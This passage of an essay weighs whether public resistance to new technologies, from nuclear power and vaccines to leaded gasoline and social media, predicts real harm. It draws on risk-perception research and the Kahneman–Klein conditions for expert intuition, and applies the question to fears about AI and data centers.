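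Slovic, whose papers Sunstein was reviewing, believes that ordinary people have a "rival rationality", because they count things such as consent and fairness that a death toll omits. After Sunstein published a book on the subject, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that rules about risk also endorse some cultural values over others, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They grant that hiding it might be the best defense of Sunstein's program, since an open contest over whose values the law endorses could be divisive and illiberal. They also admit that it is hard to design rational procedures that respond to the public. *Risk regulation* (2006), a short notice of the exchange, found their suggestions on this point rather vague.

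In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1991) also argues that citizens should have more influence over risk decisions, and that officials should mediate ethical conflicts instead of imposing the experts' will. She notes that only 10 to 12 percent of Americans would choose to live within a mile of a nuclear plant or hazardous waste facility. Industry spokespeople blame ignorance and paranoia, but she thinks neither that charge nor the countercharge of reckless endangerment frames the dispute properly.

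These critics make a good case that experts shouldn't settle questions of value alone. That doesn't mean public fear predicts how many people a hazard will kill better than expert estimates do, and Sunstein's evidence on that narrower question is stronger. But he measures the public's errors against the experts' estimates, so if the experts were wrong, he would count a correct public judgment as an error.

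Researchers can estimate the risk from radon by counting lung cancers in thousands of homes. No comparable statistics exist on whether people will lose control of AI, so "follow the evidence" is much less useful advice for that risk. A cost-benefit analysis would need somebody's guess at the probability of losing control, and AI researchers' guesses at the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad differ enormously.

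### Learning to have good hunches

Some hunches deserve a lot of trust. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular babies and worked out which signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

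In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein use the example of nurses to explain when intuition works. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying intuition's failures and Klein its successes, so they expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain real signs of what is coming, and people need enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have learned them.

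Stock traders fail the first condition, because if anyone could see a reliable sign that a share would rise, its price would have risen already. Long-range political forecasters fail it too. In a study by Philip Tetlock, experts did no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early-twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked it by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

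Nobody has had practice with AI much smarter than people. Without a chance to learn, Kahneman and Klein write, a valid intuition "can only be due to a lucky accident or to magic". By that standard, a gut feeling about such AI doesn't reflect skill, whether it comes from a truck driver or an engineer. People can still reason about this kind of AI, as Mowshowitz does, but we should judge those arguments by their premises.

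Today's chatbots offer more practice. An accountant who asks one about tax rules will soon find out which answers to distrust. However, companies release new versions every few months, so last year's lessons may no longer hold. Some of the feedback is also misleading. Until their exam, the Turkish students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot had good reason to think it was helping them learn.

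Most adults have far more experience with companies than with AI. They have dealt with contracts that contained a catch, apps that got worse once everyone depended on them, and employers who promised that a reorganization would not eliminate any jobs. When residents distrust a developer who asks a town council for secrecy, they are relying on patterns that are more regular than any available for predicting AI. This fits the modest form of the foresight claim, in which people reach a sound judgment without predicting anything.

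Even so, the feedback they get is incomplete, because residents learn whether a company keeps its promises only if their town accepts the data center. People who always refuse could become very confident in their suspicions without ever testing them.

### What the record looks like

These seven cases show what happened when people did or didn't resist earlier technologies. In some they were wrong to resist, and in others they were wrong not to.

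| Technology | What the public feared | What experts said | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | Accidents, radiation and waste | Most thought it much safer than the public did | A few serious accidents, but far fewer deaths than coal for the same electricity |
| Genetically modified food | Illness from eating it, damage to nature | Most considered it as safe to eat as other food | No good evidence of illness after three decades, though some weeds now survive weedkiller |
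| Vaccines | Contamination and injury, and later autism | Nearly all said the benefits far outweigh the risks | Vaccination wiped out smallpox, and large studies found no link with autism |
| Rural electrification | Fire, electric shock, debt and ugly towers | Engineers favored it, while many power companies doubted that farmers would pay | Nearly all American farms had electricity within about 20 years |
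| National Data Center, 1965 | A government file on every citizen | The economists who proposed it saw a tool for research | Congress objected, and nobody built it |
| Leaded gasoline | Poisoning, but only briefly | Some doctors warned against it, while industry scientists defended it for decades | It damaged children's brains around the world |
| Social media | Rather little at first | They disagreed, and many were hopeful | It has harmed some users, but researchers dispute how much |

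Public fears of nuclear power are hard to judge as simply right or wrong. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody, yet it led to stricter rules and more opposition around the world. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, killing about 30 people within months and perhaps thousands later through cancer. People who feared that a reactor could cause a catastrophe were right, but those who thought nuclear power more dangerous than the alternatives were wrong, because coal smoke kills people every day without an accident. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* contrasts the protests that helped slow nuclear power with the Luddites' failure to stop the machines, but whether a protest succeeds doesn't show whether the protesters were right.

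Trusting every public hunch about vaccines would also have been a mistake. In 1955 one company sold batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralyzed about 200 people and killed 10. Americans had been eager for the vaccine and did not foresee this danger. Fear that vaccines cause autism, however, spread widely after a 1998 paper that its journal later retracted.

Rural electrification may barely count as a case of resistance. Some people protested against the power line towers, and in 1937 the federal government put up posters to promote electricity. But many farmers wanted electricity badly enough to form cooperatives to get it. A historian who looks for resistance to a technology will almost always find some, so the score depends on how much resistance a case needs to count.

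The National Data Center was a plan to bring federal statistical records into one place. The legal scholar Arthur Miller called it a "lightning rod for the vague feelings of discontent" that computers had caused, and people now write much the same about AI data centers. Nobody can say whether the center would have done harm, but governments and companies later built far larger collections of personal data, and some misused the data or let thieves steal it. This suggests that people who objected to the plan had noticed a real danger.

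Early public fear of leaded gasoline was justified. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery went mad and died from lead poisoning, newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and several places banned the fuel. A committee appointed by the U.S. surgeon general then found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research. Scientists paid by the industry did much of the research that followed. Drivers used the fuel for another half century with little protest. The workers' deaths were dramatic, but the damage to children was slow and invisible, and parents could not have connected it with passing cars.

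People also seem to have noticed the dangers of social media late, since most Americans still thought well of technology companies in 2015. That experience may be one reason they are quicker to object to AI.

### Why remembered cases mislead

If we leave out the National Data Center, the public resisted all four technologies that did much more good than harm and mostly accepted the two that did serious damage. These cases were chosen to illustrate errors, so they can't tell us how well public resistance predicts harm. Taken literally, they give a likelihood ratio of zero, which would absurdly make resistance to AI proof that AI is safe.

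Cases in which the public was right are also easy to find. In the 1950s, many Americans feared fallout from nuclear weapons tests while government scientists reassured them. In 1990, Congress agreed to compensate people downwind who had developed cancer. Around 1990, British ministers were telling the public that beef was safe despite mad cow disease. The human form of the disease later killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than many had feared.

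Much of this selection happens in memory. In the example of 100 hypothetical technologies, the public resisted 16 harmful ones and 48 harmless ones. If people remember three-quarters of the fears that came true, because disasters make good stories, but only one in eight of the fears that didn't, they will recall 12 harmful technologies and 6 harmless ones. They will conclude that two-thirds of the technologies people resist are harmful, when the true figure is a quarter. A technology enthusiast who collects funny stories about people afraid of trains or telephones will instead underestimate that share.

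Almost nobody remembers the harmless technologies that people calmly accepted, because there is no story to tell about them. But without counting them, we can't tell what share of harmless technologies the public resists. We need that share to calculate the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly public resistance suggests that a technology is harmful.

A fair test would begin with a list of technologies compiled by someone who didn't know how the public had reacted to them, such as every major consumer technology introduced in certain decades. One group of researchers would use newspapers and polls of the time to rate public resistance to each technology. Another group, who hadn't seen those ratings, would judge the harm. The researchers would have to agree beforehand on how much harm counts and how long to wait for it, since leaded gasoline might have seemed harmless in 1935.

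Public resistance to a technology can change how it turns out, which makes it hard to judge later whether the fear was justified. Nuclear plants may be safer because protesters and regulators demanded more of them. If public pressure leads to stricter rules for AI and nothing terrible happens, a later historian could easily record the fear as a false alarm, even if the rules prevented the harm.
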